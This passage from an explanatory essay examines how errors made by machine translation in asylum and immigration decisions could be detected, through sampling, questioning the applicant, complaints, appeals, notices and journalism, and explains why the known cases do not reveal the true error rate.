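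The result depends heavily on what she counts as one translation. If she checks 300 utterances and finds no errors, she can put the error rate per utterance below 1 percent. But at a rate of 1 percent, about 98 percent of interviews with 400 utterances would contain at least one error. To show that fewer than one interview in a hundred contains an error, she would have to check 300 whole interviews and find none. She can't save work by taking 300 utterances from three interviews, because errors cluster by speaker and she would learn mostly about those three people.

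Each language also needs its own sample, because accuracy in Spanish is weak evidence of accuracy in Tigrinya. An office that handles 20 languages would need about 6,000 checks to reach the 1 percent standard in all of them. At 20 dollars for a short passage, that costs 120,000 dollars, which a national asylum office can afford. Checking whole interviews would cost many times more. A rare language may also have fewer than 300 interviews in a year, in which case the office could check all of them, or accept a weaker standard and keep using interpreters for that language.

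### Asking about the contradiction

An officer who finds a contradiction in an applicant's story can ask her about it before he decides. If a competent interpreter puts the question, the applicant can answer that she never said "we", which gives the officer a reason to look at the original. This can happen even if he didn't already suspect the translation, as long as he accepts that the contradiction may have an explanation.

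Home Office guidance tells caseworkers to give claimants a chance to explain inconsistencies, but they often don't. In the UNHCR audit, 27 of 60 interviews ended with doubts about credibility unresolved, and the Home Office decided 17 of those cases without another interview. Some refusals relied on doubts that nobody had raised with the applicant. Better compliance with the guidance would catch some translation errors without any new rule on AI.

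The question helps only if the mistranslation produced a visible contradiction. If the app dropped the detail that would have qualified her as a refugee, the two accounts may agree, and the officer would then have no discrepancy to ask about.

### Complaints to an office that lost its staff

People can complain only about errors they know of. A detainee hears the officer's question but doesn't see what he writes down as her answer. If she learns of an error, it may be months later, from a refusal letter in English that cites a contradiction and doesn't mention translation. She then has to work out what happened, find the right office and write to it in a language she doesn't know. She may also worry that complaining about officials will hurt her claim.

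The US Department of Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigates complaints against the department. In a 2023 review, the office counted 208 allegations about language access over five years, the Los Angeles Times reported. That is about 42 a year, and the department detains hundreds of thousands of people in a typical year. The office opened 116 investigations and made 118 recommendations. Researchers at the Cardozo School of Law in New York obtained departmental records for 2016 to 2022 and counted more than 800 language complaints, so the total depends on the period and on what counts as a complaint.

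Even 800 is a small number, and the cases in the newspaper's account mostly involve people who got no help. One man, who spoke the West African language Soninke, didn't know why he was in detention because all his papers were in English and nobody at the facility understood him. He did know that he had no interpreter. If an app had spoken to him in passable Soninke but written something different in his file, he would have seen less reason to complain, even though the file might have been worse.

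The civil rights office could look for a pattern across many facilities, which no individual detainee can do. In March 2025 the department moved to dismiss nearly all of the office's staff, roughly 150 people, and accused it and two other oversight offices of obstructing immigration enforcement. After civil rights groups sued, the department said the office still existed and would carry out the duties Congress had given it. There can therefore still be an office to receive complaints, but far fewer people remain to investigate them. An agency could also cut its own staff who do sampling, although a court or legislature could at least see that the annual figures had stopped.

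### What an appeal can catch

An appeal brings in a lawyer, who may read the file more closely than anyone has before. The Los Angeles Times describes the case of Vrej, an Armenian speaker from Iran who lost his first hearing in a US immigration court. His new lawyer read the transcript and repeatedly saw the word "Untranslated" where his answers should have been. The court had given him an interpreter from Armenia who didn't understand his dialect and eventually told the judge so. Vrej appealed and got another hearing, but by then he had spent nearly two years in detention.

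His lawyer could see the failure in the English transcript because the interpreter had left gaps. A translation system given an unfamiliar dialect will often produce a sentence anyway, in which case the transcript would have shown a man giving strange answers. To find the error, the lawyer would have had to order the audio and pay an Armenian speaker to listen to it, without knowing there was an error.

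Appeals are also slow. In the UK, 80,333 asylum appeals were waiting at the end of 2025 and waits had reached 63 weeks, according to Particle.news' *UK Asylum Appeals Hit Record 80,333 as Waits Stretch to 63 Weeks*. An agency that deleted recordings after 90 days, as Illinois police normally do, would have destroyed the evidence long before the hearing. An appeal judge who hears the applicant through a good interpreter may believe her despite the mistranslated account in her file. But her new account may also contradict the mistranslated one, and then the appeal repeats the original problem.

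People seldom challenge an error that helped them, so complaints and appeals are biased in a way that random sampling is not. If an app turns "I left because I had no work" into "I left because I could not work there safely", an official may grant asylum because of the error, and the applicant may never know about it. UNHCR's auditors thought British asylum interviews were weak enough to produce both wrongful grants and wrongful refusals.

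### Telling the person affected

Telling people that a text was machine translated could give them a reason to ask for the original. The Home Office tells asylum claimants nothing about the tools it uses on their cases, and Norris told Parliament that adding AI had not changed this. Three barristers commissioned by the Open Rights Group concluded in March 2026 that parts of the Home Office's use of AI in asylum cases are probably unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know about it, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*.

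Notices depend more than the other checks do on whether officials label a tool as AI. An official who doesn't think of a translation app as AI won't send a notice about AI. A rule could avoid this by requiring a notice whenever the English text in a file is a translation, whether a person or a machine made it. With the notice, the agency could send the affected person the passages it relied on, in English and in her own language, and a deadline for objecting.

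A notice saying only that software may have assisted with her case would be much less useful, because she couldn't tell from it whether the software had made a mistake. If every letter contained the same notice, lawyers would soon skip it too. Showing her the translation takes extra work, because someone has to translate the English back into her language. If the agency uses software for that, the back-translation may hide the error.

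### Incident databases and reporters

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm that people attribute to AI, has an entry on the Pashto pronoun case. The editors took the case from the Rest of World article, so the entry is not independent evidence. Such a database also has the labelling problem, because people who regard a bad translation as a clerical mistake have no reason to report it as an AI incident.

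Confidential reporting works better in aviation than in machine translation, partly because pilots usually know when they have made a mistake. An officer who relied on a mistranslation doesn't know there is anything to report.

Journalists and campaigners have found more, mainly by obtaining documents. The refugee-vetting manual, the logs of California's court app and the Home Office's 203 checks all became public because people outside government kept asking for information. The Open Rights Group's investigation took six months, eleven parliamentary questions and ten information requests, five of which the Home Office refused because of cost. The investigation has had some effect. According to Bot Mutiny, the UK's borders inspector asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, and the data regulator is investigating the Home Office's refusal to explain how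 staff use the tools.

This kind of reporting is good at uncovering a policy or tool that an agency hasn't disclosed. It rarely uncovers a particular mistranslation, because the reporter needs the file, the original words and a translator, and usually the consent of a person who has good reason to avoid publicity. Few newsrooms can do this often enough to serve as a regular check.

### Why known cases don't reveal the error rate

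Every documented case in this field is one that somebody noticed. The number of known cases depends on how many translations there were (N), what share of them contained a consequential error (e), and what share of those errors became public (d):

known cases = N × e × d

Suppose officials have relied on 100,000 machine-translated statements and five errors are publicly known. If one error in ten becomes public, there were 50 errors, a rate of 0.05 percent. If only one in 5,000 does, there were 25,000, a rate of 25 percent. The five known cases are compatible with either rate. Nobody knows d, the share of errors that become public, for translation, but the Home Office's inbox suggests it could be very small.

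Known cases also aren't typical of the rest. The asylum cases mostly involve written statements that reached one organisation with its own translators, and the police cases mostly involve Spanish-speaking drivers who were carrying drugs and had a lawyer. Spanish appears so often because the United States has many Spanish speakers and many people who can check the translations. This doesn't mean the software is worst in Spanish. Other languages may have no known cases because no one was there to notice the errors.

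The Kansas ruling and the California logs show that machine translation can cause serious misunderstandings in official settings and how such errors arise, but not how common they are. The lack of published asylum refusals from 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle that either, because better software or fewer people checking could explain it. An agency that had kept the original words could find out which explanation was right by checking a few hundred randomly chosen translations in each language.
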